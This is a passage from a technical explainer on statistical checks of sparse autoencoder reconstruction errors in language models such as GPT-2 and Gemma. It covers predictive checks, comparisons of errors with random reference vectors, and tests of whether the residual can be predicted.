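An SAE's residual vectors have too many dimensions to plot directly, but the comparison works equally well with a number in place of the plot. Bayesian statisticians call this a predictive check. George Box proposed a version in 1980, Donald Rubin developed the one now in common use in 1984, and Andrew Gelman, Xiao-Li Meng and Hal Stern extended it in 1996.

Fitting a Bayesian model gives a posterior, which is a probability distribution over the model's parameters $\theta$ given the data $y$. To run the check, the analyst draws one set of parameters from the posterior, simulates a new data set $y^{\text{rep}}$ from the model with those parameters, and calculates a chosen discrepancy $T$ for the simulated data and for the real data. After many repetitions, the analyst counts how often the simulated discrepancy was at least as large as the real one. That share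 estimates

$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}},\theta) \ge T(y,\theta)\,\big|\,y\big)$$

A value near zero means the model almost never produces a discrepancy as large as the observed one. Box drew the parameters from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, so a badly chosen prior could make a good model fail. Rubin drew them from the posterior instead. Gelman, Meng and Stern extended the method to let $T$ depend on the parameters as well as the data, as a sum of squared residuals does.

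In the Anscombe example, $T$ could be the share of the residual sum of squares that adding a squared term removes. Its distribution doesn't depend on the slope, intercept or noise level, so the check gives the figures at the start of this section, with $p$ about 0.49 for set I and practically zero for set II.

The choice of $T$ determines which faults the check can find. If $T$ is the average of $y$, then $p$ is near 0.5 for all four of Anscombe's sets, because the fit has already matched that average. Most discrepancies have a milder form of this problem, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to check it. This tends to pull $p$ towards 0.5, so faults can go unnoticed.

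Both procedures need a way to simulate the residual, and most explanations of neural networks don't supply one. A regression model includes a distribution for the noise, whereas an SAE predicts $\hat h$ and specifies only that $h - \hat h$ should be small. The researcher has to add an assumption about the residual and simulate from that. In 2024, the interpretation of a surprising result about GPT-2 came to depend on this assumption.

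### SAE errors against random vectors of the same length

Wes Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, asked whether an SAE's error disturbs a network more than a random error of the same size. The network was GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The SAEs, by Joseph Bloom, had 32 times as many features as that. For each activation $h$ with reconstruction $\hat h$, the reference was a random point at the same distance:

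$$h_{\text{rand}} = h + \|\hat h - h\|\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Here $g$ is a vector of independent normal random numbers, so the reference is isotropic, meaning every direction is equally likely. Gurnee put either $\hat h$ or $h_{\text{rand}}$ into the network at one layer and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, averaged over 2 million tokens. If only the length of the error mattered, the two averages would be about equal.

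The SAE reconstructions gave 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL divergence of the random points, depending on the layer. Gurnee then tried to rule out some simple explanations:

- SAEs tend to produce reconstructions that are too short. But shortening the original activation to the length of the reconstruction, without changing its direction, hardly affected the predictions.
- Errors at neighbouring tokens might add up in the SAE's case and cancel in the random one. But replacing the activation at a single token left the SAE's effect on that token's prediction more than twice as large.
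- A few extreme tokens might dominate the average. But the whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the SAE.

For some individual tokens, Gurnee also compared the SAE's KL divergence with those of 500 random vectors, a lineup that uses numbers instead of plots. Many reconstructions fell in the middle of the random ones, but many others had far higher divergences than nearly all of them. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the average ratio was lower, between 0.9 and 1.7.

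Gurnee concluded that SAEs "make systematic, rather than random, errors", and that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the network. Gurnee also pointed out a possible flaw in the comparison. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 500, and the network mostly ignores the rest. Half of a random vector's squared length is then in the dimensions the network mostly ignores, while an SAE's error may be entirely in the other 500.

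A short calculation shows how large this effect could be. For a small displacement $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where the matrix $F$ records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Now compare isotropic displacements in $d$ dimensions with displacements that have the same average squared length but are spread over directions in the same way as the activations, whose covariance matrix is $\Sigma$. The ratio of the average KL divergences is

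$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{matched}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{isotropic}}} \approx \frac{d\,\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(F)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In Gurnee's hypothetical case the ratio is 2. It would reach 4.5 if the activations varied in 22% of the dimensions and the network responded only to those. So even the largest excess could arise without any fault in the SAE's features. The approximation holds only for small displacements, though, and SAE errors may be too large for it.

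### Matching the reference to the activations

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, drew random activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. They found that moving towards these activations changed GPT-2's output much more than moving in isotropic directions, which they called a poor baseline. But their own directions were flawed, because moving the original activation $h$ towards a random activation $a$, along $a - h$, removes part of $h$ as well as adding some of $a$. Removing part of $h$ can change the output a lot by itself.

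Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by taking the difference between two activations that have nothing to do with $h$:

| Reference | Direction | What it keeps from real activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic | random, all directions equally likely | nothing |
| Covariance-matched difference | $a - h$, with $a$ simulated | mean and covariance, but it subtracts $h$ |
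| Covariance-matched mixture | $a_1 - a_2$, both simulated | covariance (the means cancel) |
| Real mixture | $h_1 - h_2$, from two other tokens | covariance and any finer structure |

They scaled each direction to the length they wanted to test and added it to $h$. On average, directions that subtracted $h$ changed the output more than the mixtures did, and the covariance-matched mixture changed it more than isotropic vectors did. The two mixtures had nearly the same effect. Heimersheim later added a note to the earlier post, expressing less confidence in its finding that directions towards real activations are especially sensitive.

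Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. The SAE reconstructions still changed the predictions much more than isotropic vectors of the same length. Most of this excess disappeared when they compared the reconstructions with either mixture instead, and at layer 6 the SAEs had almost the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixture. The match was much looser at some other layers. In a forum post on the same work (2024), Lee and Heimersheim suggest that the reference, the SAEs or some peculiarity of the layers could be the cause.

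*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had reached a similar view a month earlier with a different method. The researchers moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. This was about step 41.1 for a target that was another real activation, 41.5 for the SAE reconstruction of one, and 52.5 for a random vector. By this measure, reconstructions behave almost like real activations, with a small systematic shift.

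Gurnee's measurements therefore hold up, but they no longer support the conclusion that SAE errors are unusually harmful. An error along the directions in which activations normally vary does more damage than an error in a random direction, and the SAE's error does about as much damage as we would expect from its directions.

This is still a long way from showing that the error is unstructured. If an activation is a sum of features $d_i$ in amounts $f_i$, as SAEs assume, then the real mixture is

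$$h_1 - h_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(h_1) - f_i(h_2)\big]\,d_i$$

which is itself a combination of the network's features. So matching this reference means that the SAE's error disturbs the network about as much as a random bundle of features would. An SAE that had missed many real features could easily leave an error like that. The comparison also uses only one discrepancy, the average KL divergence, and a residual can be ordinary in that respect and structured in another. Engels and colleagues describe Gurnee's effect as having disappeared under the new reference, in the same paper in which they found much of the error vector to be predictable.

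A large KL divergence would not have proved the features wrong either. Heimersheim and Mendel expected networks to suppress small disturbances spread over many features and to respond to larger changes in a few. If they are right, an SAE with the correct directions but slightly wrong coefficients would make errors concentrated on a few real features, and these errors would disturb the network more than random vectors do. The large divergence would then come from how the SAE computes its coefficients, not from its dictionary.

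Covariance matching could also distort the reference if the covariance estimate included first tokens, where massive activations often occur. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 can account for nearly all of the variance in GPT-2. A simulated direction with that covariance would lie mostly along PC1, where SAEs make hardly any error. However, a large distortion is unlikely, because only about one real pair in 64 would include a first token in sequences of 128 tokens, and the real mixture gave nearly the same KL divergence as the simulated one.

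To avoid the question of covariance, a researcher could instead build the reference by taking the SAE's error from a different token, scaling it to the right length, and adding it to $h$. This applies the permutation idea to errors. It keeps the directions the SAE tends to get wrong but breaks their link to the particular input, so any remaining excess would come from that link.

Explanations can also do better than the reference, which also needs explaining. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's predictions as well as, or instead of, its activations. When they lengthened these SAEs' errors, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The forum post suggests that one type of end-to-end SAE keeps its KL divergence low by using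 directions in which real activations rarely vary. If so, its low KL divergence would be partly a sign that its features are not the network's own.

### References in later work

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) return to the question of the right reference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, but for SAE features rather than SAE errors. They rotated activations towards each of two directions and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how much rotation it took before the later layers responded strongly. They summarize the results in an exponent. If it is 2, a mixture needs as much rotation as a single direction, once each direction is scaled by its own sensitivity. If it is above 2, mixtures need more rotation, so the single directions are special to the network.

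Their strictest reference averages 30 differences between randomly paired real activations, which preserves the covariance. The mean exponent was 2.05 for this reference, 2.03 for isotropic directions, and 2.28 for the most active features of an SAE on an early layer of Gemma-2-9B. Choosing between isotropic and covariance-preserving references therefore made almost no difference here, although it had changed the conclusion about SAE errors. How much the choice of reference matters depends on the discrepancy being measured.

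Even a reference with the right mean and covariance can differ from real activations in ways that affect the network. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, passed real and simulated activations through blocks of layers in three models. Real activations usually grew moderately in length, while simulated ones with the same mean and covariance shrank at many layers. Given one real and one simulated activation at random, the probability that this growth ranked them correctly at the best layers was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing.

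This is a reason to prefer references built from real activations. It doesn't overturn the reply to Gurnee, because Lee and Heimersheim used simulated activations only to choose a direction and got nearly the same result with real ones.

In late 2026, researchers were still adding references to guard against the problem. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) tests whether particular SAE features control a model's output of personal information. One control replaces the feature's direction with an isotropic one of equal strength. Isotropic vectors might do too much damage for purely geometric reasons, so the paper adds a second control that uses the directions of 20 other active features from the same SAE, at the same positions and strength. In Gurnee's experiment, isotropic vectors did too little damage, so a researcher can't correct for an isotropic reference by assuming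 it always errs the same way.

Other references replace more than the direction of an error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses partly random dictionaries, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses untrained networks.

None of these later experiments repeats Gurnee's comparison on the errors of newer SAEs, or explains why the match varied between layers of GPT-2.

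### How large a misfit is worth finding

One objection to this procedure is that no useful model is exactly true, so a test with enough data will reject all of them. If the real average differs from the reference by $\delta$ standard deviations, the test statistic grows roughly as $\delta\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent observations. With 2 million observations, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations gives a statistic of 2.8, above the usual threshold of about 2. Tokens from the same text are not independent, which weakens the effect, but interpretability researchers can collect more of them. These researchers also already know that their explanations are not exactly right, since the network has no noise.

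Li and colleagues measured how far this sensitivity goes beyond what people can see. They simulated regressions with a known fault, either a missing curve or noise of uneven size, and showed the residual plots in lineups to 443 people recruited online. They also ran a conventional test designed for each fault. For curves this was the RESET test, which adds powers of the predicted value to the equation and checks whether they improve the fit. For uneven noise it was the Breusch–Pagan test, which checks whether the squared residuals depend on the inputs. These are the results for evenly spread inputs:

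| Fault | Rejected by the conventional test | Rejected by viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing curve | 69% | 32% |
| Uneven noise | 76% | 56% |

The conventional test rejected every lineup that the viewers rejected, with one exception. It also correctly rejected others, since the researchers had put faults in them. Li and colleagues argue that many of those faults were too small to affect later analysis, and that the viewers' decisions were therefore more practical. Lowering the significance threshold to 0.001 and below did not bring the conventional tests into complete agreement with the viewers.

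The viewers also had the advantage that nobody had to tell them what to look for. The RESET test in its recommended form was poor at detecting a curve with many turns, because it included too few powers of the prediction. The Breusch–Pagan test had little power to detect a curve missing from the model, whatever its shape.

But the visibility of a pattern in the residuals is a poor guide to its importance. Box stated the general principle in 1976: "the scientist must be alert to what is importantly wrong". The residuals of NIST's load cell were tiny, but they mattered for calibration. In a language model, a clear curve in a plot of SAE errors may reflect something that has no effect on the output, while a rare dangerous behaviour may be invisible among thousands of ordinary points. Li and colleagues leave open how much departure is too much.

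A better reply to the objection is to decide in advance how large a departure would matter, and to test for that. Suppose a researcher measures the ratio between the average KL divergence from SAE errors and that from a reference, and decides beforehand that an excess of up to 25% is tolerable. The question is then whether the ratio exceeds 1.25, and an interval estimate can answer it:

| 95% interval for the ratio | Test of whether the ratio is exactly 1 | Test against a limit of 1.25 |
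| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | fail | the excess is tolerable |
| 0.90 to 1.70 | pass | undecided |
| 1.40 to 1.50 | fail | the excess is too large |

The usual test rejects the explanation in the top row for a trivial excess and passes the one in the middle row because there is too little data. With the limit, more data narrows the interval and settles the question either way. The limit also shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to rely on the explanation. They must show that the whole interval lies below 1.25, so a small experiment that finds nothing is not enough.

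The limit has to come from how the explanation will be used, such as how much the predictions can change before a monitor that relies on the SAE misses something. A researcher who picks the limit or the reference after seeing the results can make almost any explanation pass. For example, the SAE errors that Gurnee measured at layer 6 of GPT-2 are far above a limit of 1.25 when the reference is isotropic, but close to 1 when it has the covariance of the activations.

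## Testing whether the residual can be predicted

If an explanation is right, its residuals should be hard to predict. A researcher can test this by training a second model to predict them. If that model does better than chance on residuals it was not trained on, the explanation has missed a pattern. The check on Anscombe's data, which measured how much of the residual a squared term removes, was a small example of this test.

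### The test as an algorithm

Statisticians call this a residual prediction test. A general version has four steps:

1. Fit the explanation and calculate its residuals.
2. On some of the cases, train a flexible predictor, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), to predict the residual from the inputs.
3. Score the predictor on the remaining cases, for example by its R-squared there.
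4. Compare the score with what the predictor would get if the residual contained no signal.

Step 3 uses held-out cases because a flexible predictor can fit noise in its training cases. A linear predictor with $k$ useless inputs and $n$ training cases gets an R-squared of about $k/n$ on those cases by chance, and slightly less than zero on new ones.

There is also a way to do without held-out cases. Shah and Bühlmann (2017), in *Goodness of fit tests for high-dimensional linear models*, let the predictor overfit and correct for it by simulation. They divide the residuals of a least-squares fit by their overall length. If the linear equation is right and the noise is normal, the distribution of these scaled residuals depends on nothing unknown. The analyst can therefore simulate $B$ sets of them, as Li and colleagues did for their lineups, and run the same predictor on every set. The p-value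 is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{simulated sets that the predictor fits at least as well as the real one}\}}{B+1}$$

The predictor overfits the simulated sets as much as the real one, so overfitting alone causes no extra false alarms. If the predictor is a least-squares regression on additional variables, the procedure reduces to the standard F-test for adding those variables.

The choice of predictor can decide the result. Shah and Bühlmann used data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements for each and a score for how far the disease had progressed a year later. They tested whether a linear equation misses squares and products of the measurements. The F-test, which adds all of these terms at once, gave a p-value of about 10%. They also tried the lasso, a regression whose penalty on the size of the coefficients sets many of them to zero. At one penalty strength, the lasso fitted the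 real residuals far better than it fitted any of the simulated ones.

Reporting only the best penalty would be misleading, because an analyst who tries enough penalties will find one that works by luck. The researchers therefore ran 100 penalties on the real residuals and on every simulated set. For each set, they recorded its largest lead over the other sets at any penalty, measured in standard deviations, and then compared these maxima. The combined p-value was below 1%.

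The simulation shortcut relies on ordinary least squares. Janková, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Goodness-of-fit testing in high-dimensional generalized linear models*, cover a wider class of equations, including those that predict a probability, by splitting the data. They fit the explanation separately to each half and train the residual predictor on one of them. They then apply the predictor to the inputs of the other half and calculate

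$$T = \sum_i w_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is a residual from that half, divided by its estimated noise level, and the $w_i$ are the predictions, rescaled so that their squares sum to 1. The predictor never had access to the outcomes in this half, so the noise there is as likely to lower $T$ as to raise it. In large samples, $T$ is close to a standard normal variable if the explanation is right, and it exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time whichever predictor the analyst chose.

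The lasso's penalty pulls coefficients towards zero, so the residuals depend slightly on the inputs even when the equation has the right form. Without a correction, a good predictor would detect that dependence and the test would reject a correct equation. Janková and colleagues therefore remove nearly everything that is linear in the inputs from the predictions before they calculate $T$. The same problem arises with SAEs, many of which are trained with a similar penalty.

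Splitting the data means the final statistic uses only half of it, and a different random split may give a different result. Janková and colleagues therefore suggest combining the results of several splits.

### A residual that most predictors miss

An example with exact answers shows how much depends on the predictor. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal variables. Suppose a network computes

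$$y = x_1 + 0.3\,x_1x_2$$

and the explanation says that it computes $x_1$. The residual is $0.3\,x_1x_2$, with variance 0.09. It is uncorrelated with $x_1$, so the variance of $y$ is 1.09 and the explanation's R-squared is $1 - 0.09/1.09 = 0.917$.

That is a high score for an explanation that omits a mechanism. The network multiplies $x_1$ by $1 + 0.3x_2$, so $x_2$ controls how strongly it responds to $x_1$. The factor is 0.4 when $x_2 = -2$ and 1.6 when $x_2 = 2$. It is negative on about one input in 2,300, and on those inputs the explanation gets the sign of the output wrong.

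With unlimited data, predictors of this residual would score as follows:

| What the predictor can express | R-squared on the residual |
| --- | --- |
| A linear function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 |
| Any curve in $x_1$ plus any curve in $x_2$ | 0 |
| One average for each of the four combinations of signs | 0.41 |
| A line in $x_2$, with one slope for positive $x_1$ and another for negative | 0.64 |
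| A multiple of the product $x_1x_2$ | 1 |

The zeros arise because the residual averages zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$. Plotting its average against a single input would therefore reveal nothing, and neither would fitting a predictor that adds up a separate effect for each input, however flexible those effects are.

The score of 0.64 is $2/\pi$. Among inputs with positive $x_1$, the average of $x_1$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the best line in $x_2$ has slope $0.3\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and explains $0.09 \times 2/\pi$ of the total variance of 0.09. Among inputs with negative $x_1$, the slope has the same size but the opposite sign, so the two slopes cancel in the full data.

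Decision trees can represent this pattern, but the algorithm that grows them may have trouble finding it. It usually chooses the single cut that helps most at each stage. Here, no first cut on either variable helps, because the average residual is zero on both sides. With limited data, a random forest finds the pattern only after making some cuts more or less by chance.

The size of a residual can also be predictable when its sign isn't. For example, a weighted sum of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ scores 0 as a predictor of the residual but 0.5 as a predictor of the squared residual, because the errors are large where the inputs are large. A researcher who used this predictor to test only the residual would conclude that the residual had no structure left to find.

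### Some predictor always succeeds

Someone could object that the test is meaningless for a neural network. The residual is all lack of fit, so a powerful enough predictor must reach a score of 1. For an SAE, even a linear predictor reaches 1 if it has access to both $h$ and $\hat h$, because the residual is just $h - \hat h$.

The objection is correct about predictors in general, so finding that the residual is predictable is uninformative until the researcher specifies the kind of predictor. The simpler the successful predictor, the stronger the evidence that the explanation is systematically wrong. In the example above, adding one product term with one coefficient raises the explanation's R-squared from 0.917 to 1 and shows what the explanation lacked. A huge network that reached the same score by imitating the original model would only confirm that the original model is deterministic.

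Both the predictor's form and its inputs have to be simple. A predictor that receives $h$ and $\hat h$ can compute the residual exactly with a simple subtraction. The researcher should also fix the class of predictors in advance, along with the reference and the tolerable limit.

A failure to predict the residual is less informative when the predictor is simple rather than flexible. A score of zero from a linear predictor rules out only linear structure, and such a predictor would miss the product in the example.

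### Predicting the errors of sparse autoencoders

Engels and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 300 texts of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear predictors on a random 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000. Activations in these models have fewer than 5,000 coordinates, so a linear predictor fitted to unrelated noise would score between about −3% and 0 on the held-out activations.

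They predicted two things from the activation $h$:

| Target | R-squared on held-out activations | Change with SAE size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared length of the error, $\lVert e\rVert^2$ | 70 to 95% | Mostly lower for wider and sparser SAEs |
| The error vector $e$ itself | 15 to 72% | Lower for wider SAEs and for those with more active features |

The length of the error was less predictable in the first few and last few layers. Engels and colleagues also tested whether something simpler could explain the result by trying to predict the length from the token's identity, the number of active features, the length of the activation, and the model's loss. On Gemma 2 9B, all of these were much worse predictors than the full activation, except for token identity in the first few layers.

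They also found that multiplying a small SAE's errors by a constant predicts a larger SAE's errors on each token. So both SAEs have their largest errors on the same passages.

The random split puts tokens from the same text in both the training and test sets, so the predictors may have learned regularities of those 300 texts as well as of the SAE. Holding out whole texts would be a stricter test. The R-squared for the error vector is also an average over coordinates, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, is not the share of total error variance explained. If one coordinate had 99% of the error variance and an R-squared of 0, and another had the remaining 1% and an R-squared of 1, the average would be 50% but the share of variance explained would be 1%. The summary that about half of the error vector is predictable is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the error a linear correction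 would remove.

### The shrinkage explanation

The error vector could be partly predictable just because the SAE's coefficients are too small, which tends to happen when training penalizes their size. If every reconstruction pointed in the right direction but were 10% too short, the error would be $0.1h$. A linear predictor would then predict the error exactly without revealing anything about missing features.

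Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the predictor were only undoing this shrinkage, its output would point in nearly the same direction as $h$, but the cosine between them was about 0.5 rather than close to 1.

This rules out uniform shrinkage, but a penalty can shrink some features by a larger fraction than others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that, for perpendicular features and a penalty $\lambda$ on the sum of the coefficients, the best sparse code reduces a feature's strength from $a$ to $a - \lambda/2$. Strong and weak features lose the same amount, so the error is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the active directions, which is not parallel to $h$. If the strengths of the active features had an exponential distribution, the cosine between the error and $h$ would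 be about 0.71.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) later calculated the constant by which to multiply an SAE's output for the best fit. This constant would be above 1 for SAEs that shrink their coefficients in either way. They found it very close to 1 for both Gemma Scope and their own SAEs. This is expected because both sets have a penalty on the number of active features but not on their size.

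The 10% shortfall in length is compatible with this. If no rescaling improves the fit, the error is on average at right angles to the reconstruction, $\mathbb{E}[e^\top \hat h] = 0$, and Pythagoras gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat h\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$$

A reconstruction of the right scale that misses 19% of the squared length is 10% shorter than the original, because $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Any such incomplete reconstruction is shorter than the original, so shrinkage probably explains very little of the result.

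### The part of the score that comes for free

The same equation creates another problem, though. Measure $h$ and $\hat h$ from their means. Because the error is at right angles to the reconstruction on average, $\mathbb{E}[e^\top h] = \mathbb{E}\|e\|^2$. Now predict the error with the crudest linear rule there is, a constant times the activation. The best constant is

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^\top h]}{\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|h\|^2} = \text{FVU}$$

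and the share of the error variance that it explains is also equal to the FVU. So if an SAE leaves 31% of the variance unexplained and has no shrinkage, at least 31% of its error is linearly predictable from the activation, whatever the error consists of.

Suppose an activation were a sum of features plus pure noise, and the SAE recovered the features perfectly. The SAE's error would be the noise. But the activation contains that noise, so an unusually large value in some direction is a sign that the noise there is large. If the noise lay entirely in directions that the features don't use, a linear predictor could predict it perfectly from the activation and score 1.

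In regression too, the residuals of a least-squares fit always correlate with the observed values of $y$. For Anscombe's set I, where the line is a good description, the squared correlation is 0.33. Analysts therefore plot residuals against the inputs or the predictions instead. Engels and colleagues predicted the residual from the activation, which corresponds to $y$ because it is what the SAE is trained to reconstruct.

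At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error are reported to be about equal for an SAE with 16,384 features and an FVU of about 0.31. Roughly 31 of the 50 percentage points of predictable error therefore follow automatically from the FVU. The decline in the score for larger SAEs may also be partly automatic, since this contribution shrinks along with the FVU. These comparisons are approximate, because the published scores average over coordinates, while the calculation pools the coordinates.

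The result for the length of the error doesn't have this weakness. If the error were normally distributed noise, unrelated to the features and equally large on every token, its squared length would be uncorrelated with the activation and a linear predictor would score zero. The actual scores are 70 to 95%. This is better evidence than the other finding that SAE errors are structured, although it shows only where the SAE does badly, not what it misses.

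A test of the error vector can avoid the problem by using inputs that don't contain the error. In one such test, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error of an SAE at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the earlier components whose outputs add up to the activation there. The reconstructions explained between 6 and 10% of the error, which is a small share, but none of it is guaranteed by how the error is defined.

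### Linear error and the remainder

Engels and colleagues used their predictor to split the error of each SAE in two. The linear error is what the predictor gets right, $Bh$ plus a constant for a fitted matrix $B$. The rest they call nonlinear error. Its size as a share of the activation's variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(h,\ \hat h + Bh\big)$$

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, this share hardly changed with dictionary width when the number of active features stayed the same. At the other layers tested, it fell somewhat with width, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. It was also lower for SAEs with more active features.

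At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the total error is 0.31 of the variance, so the linear and nonlinear halves are each about 0.155. Making the dictionary 64 times as wide, with a million features, lowers the total to 0.22. If the nonlinear part stays fixed, the linear part would fall to about 0.065, and the predictable share of the error would drop from 50% to about 30%. At the fitted curve's lower limit of 0.186, about 0.03 of the variance would be linear error that widening never removes.

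Engels and colleagues also tried to find better coefficients. They kept the dictionaries but replaced the formula for the coefficients with a search on each activation, using the same number of features. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed.

To find out whether the two parts differ in kind, they took a 16,384-feature SAE with parts of about equal size and trained a new SAE on each part:

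| | Trained on linear error | Trained on nonlinear error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FVU of the new SAE | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | about 5 percentage points higher | lower |
| How well a linear predictor gets the squared length of this part | better | worse |

For the second row, a language model described each new feature from examples, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. All three differences suggest that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but the first two are small. An FVU of 0.59 also means that the new SAE explained 41% of the variance in the supposedly less feature-like remainder. It's hard to say how good that is without knowing how much of the variance an SAE would explain in noise with the same covariance.

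There is some evidence about SAEs trained on noise, but it concerns how their error changes with width. Shi and colleagues recount a control experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained SAEs on normally distributed random vectors with as many dimensions as the activations of GPT-2 small. The error fell with width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for real activations. Ignoring the constant that the researchers added to their fitted curve, making the dictionary 64 times as wide would remove about 15% of the error on noise and 66% on activations. A part of the error that barely responds to width is therefore roughly what we would expect if activations have a component without sparse structure, but it doesn't prove that they have one.

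### What "nonlinear" means here

Shi and colleagues warn that the label "nonlinear error" is only relative to the predictor. It doesn't imply that the network stores features nonlinearly, as the earlier toy case of two features stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$ shows. Suppose an SAE has learned $f_1$ and missed $f_2$, so that its residual is almost exactly $-f_2$. A linear readout recovers only half of the residual's variance, so the method would count the other half as nonlinear error, even though $f_2$ is an ordinary feature with its own direction.

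Engels and colleagues found this effect in a simulation. They built artificial activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and imitated an SAE by leaving some directions out. As they left out more, the linear predictor's total error rose and then fell, tracing a parabola. They had expected the predictor to recover what was missing, because the simulation had no noise or nonlinear structure.

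The calculation in the previous part explains that shape. If the missing features hold a share $p$ of the variance and their directions are spread evenly, the best linear predictor of the error is $p$ times the activation. It explains a share $p$ of the error and leaves $p(1-p)$ of the total variance unexplained, a parabola that peaks at $p = 1/2$. Missing linear features can therefore produce a lot of "nonlinear" error if they overlap enough with the features the SAE has learned.

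The method worked much better in a more realistic simulation. Engels and colleagues started from an SAE's own reconstructions, which are sums of known features, and passed them through the SAE again with some features switched off. They added noise either to the input, to represent dense structure in the activation, or to the output, to represent error that the SAE introduces. The method's estimates of the two kinds of noise correlated with the amounts added at 0.98 and 0.90, and with the amounts of the other kind at only 0.14 and 0.10. So the split tracks real differences if the network's features overlap about as much as an SAE's do, but nobody knows whether this holds for the features SAEs miss.

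### Later tests on other dictionaries

O'Neill and colleagues came closest to a replication, repeating the analysis on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared the Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on a broad mix of text, with SAEs they had trained only on medical text (about 195,000 exam questions and similar items). They hypothesized that a dictionary of fixed size uses most of its features for common patterns and has few left for any particular subject.

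The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity. Linear predictors were less accurate at predicting their error vectors, and the lengths of those vectors, than at predicting Gemma Scope's. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs had learned linear features that the general ones missed, so their remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

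The smaller error is good evidence that the general SAEs had missed something learnable, because a better dictionary of the same kind predicts part of the old residual. The fall in linear predictability is weaker evidence, since an SAE with a lower FVU gets a lower free score and some fall was therefore expected. O'Neill and colleagues also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical SAEs. This is a share of the activation's variance, not of the error, so the nonlinear part of the error seems to have grown while the linear part shrank by a larger amount. That is hard to reconcile with their description of the nonlinear remainder as smaller. It also suggests that the constant remainder in the general SAEs depends on the dictionary or the text, not only on the layer.

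*The Geometric Wall* (2026) assumes the constant remainder exists and tries to explain it by the geometry of the activations. If the activations lie on curved surfaces, a dictionary of straight directions can only approximate them piece by piece. The paper proposes that the curvature and dimension of these surfaces may determine both how fast the error falls as the dictionary gets wider and where it levels off.

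In theory, even a perfectly trained SAE can leave regular patterns in its residual when training penalizes the sum of the coefficients, which is another reason not to treat a score of zero as the reference. Dorrell (2026) explains why in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*. Adding a pattern of activity to one feature improves the reconstruction to the extent that the pattern correlates with the residual along that feature's direction, but it also increases the penalty, because coefficients can't be negative. At an optimum, no added pattern would improve the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty. Regular patterns can therefore remain in the residual up to a limit, which rises with the strength of the penalty.

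An optimal dictionary can leave a concept in its residual if the concept varies widely while each learned feature is off, and a linear predictor may find it there. If the dictionary has a feature for "dog", it can't leave "Labrador" in the residual, because "Labrador" never occurs when "dog" is off. Error can therefore be predictable even when training is flawless, so a violation of Dorrell's limit is stronger evidence of flawed training than a positive prediction score. These conditions apply to an idealized dictionary and not directly to the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have a different penalty.

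Dorrell tested conditions of this kind on GPT-2 SAEs trained on ordinary web text. A related condition, on how pairs of features may overlap, held for all 14 million pairs on that sort of text, and it also held on English Wikipedia. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The residual condition failed most clearly on code, at features that respond to whitespace. These features had mostly marked formatting in prose, but indentation in code carries part of the program's structure, and the dictionary had left that structure in the residual.

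## Splitting the residual by input

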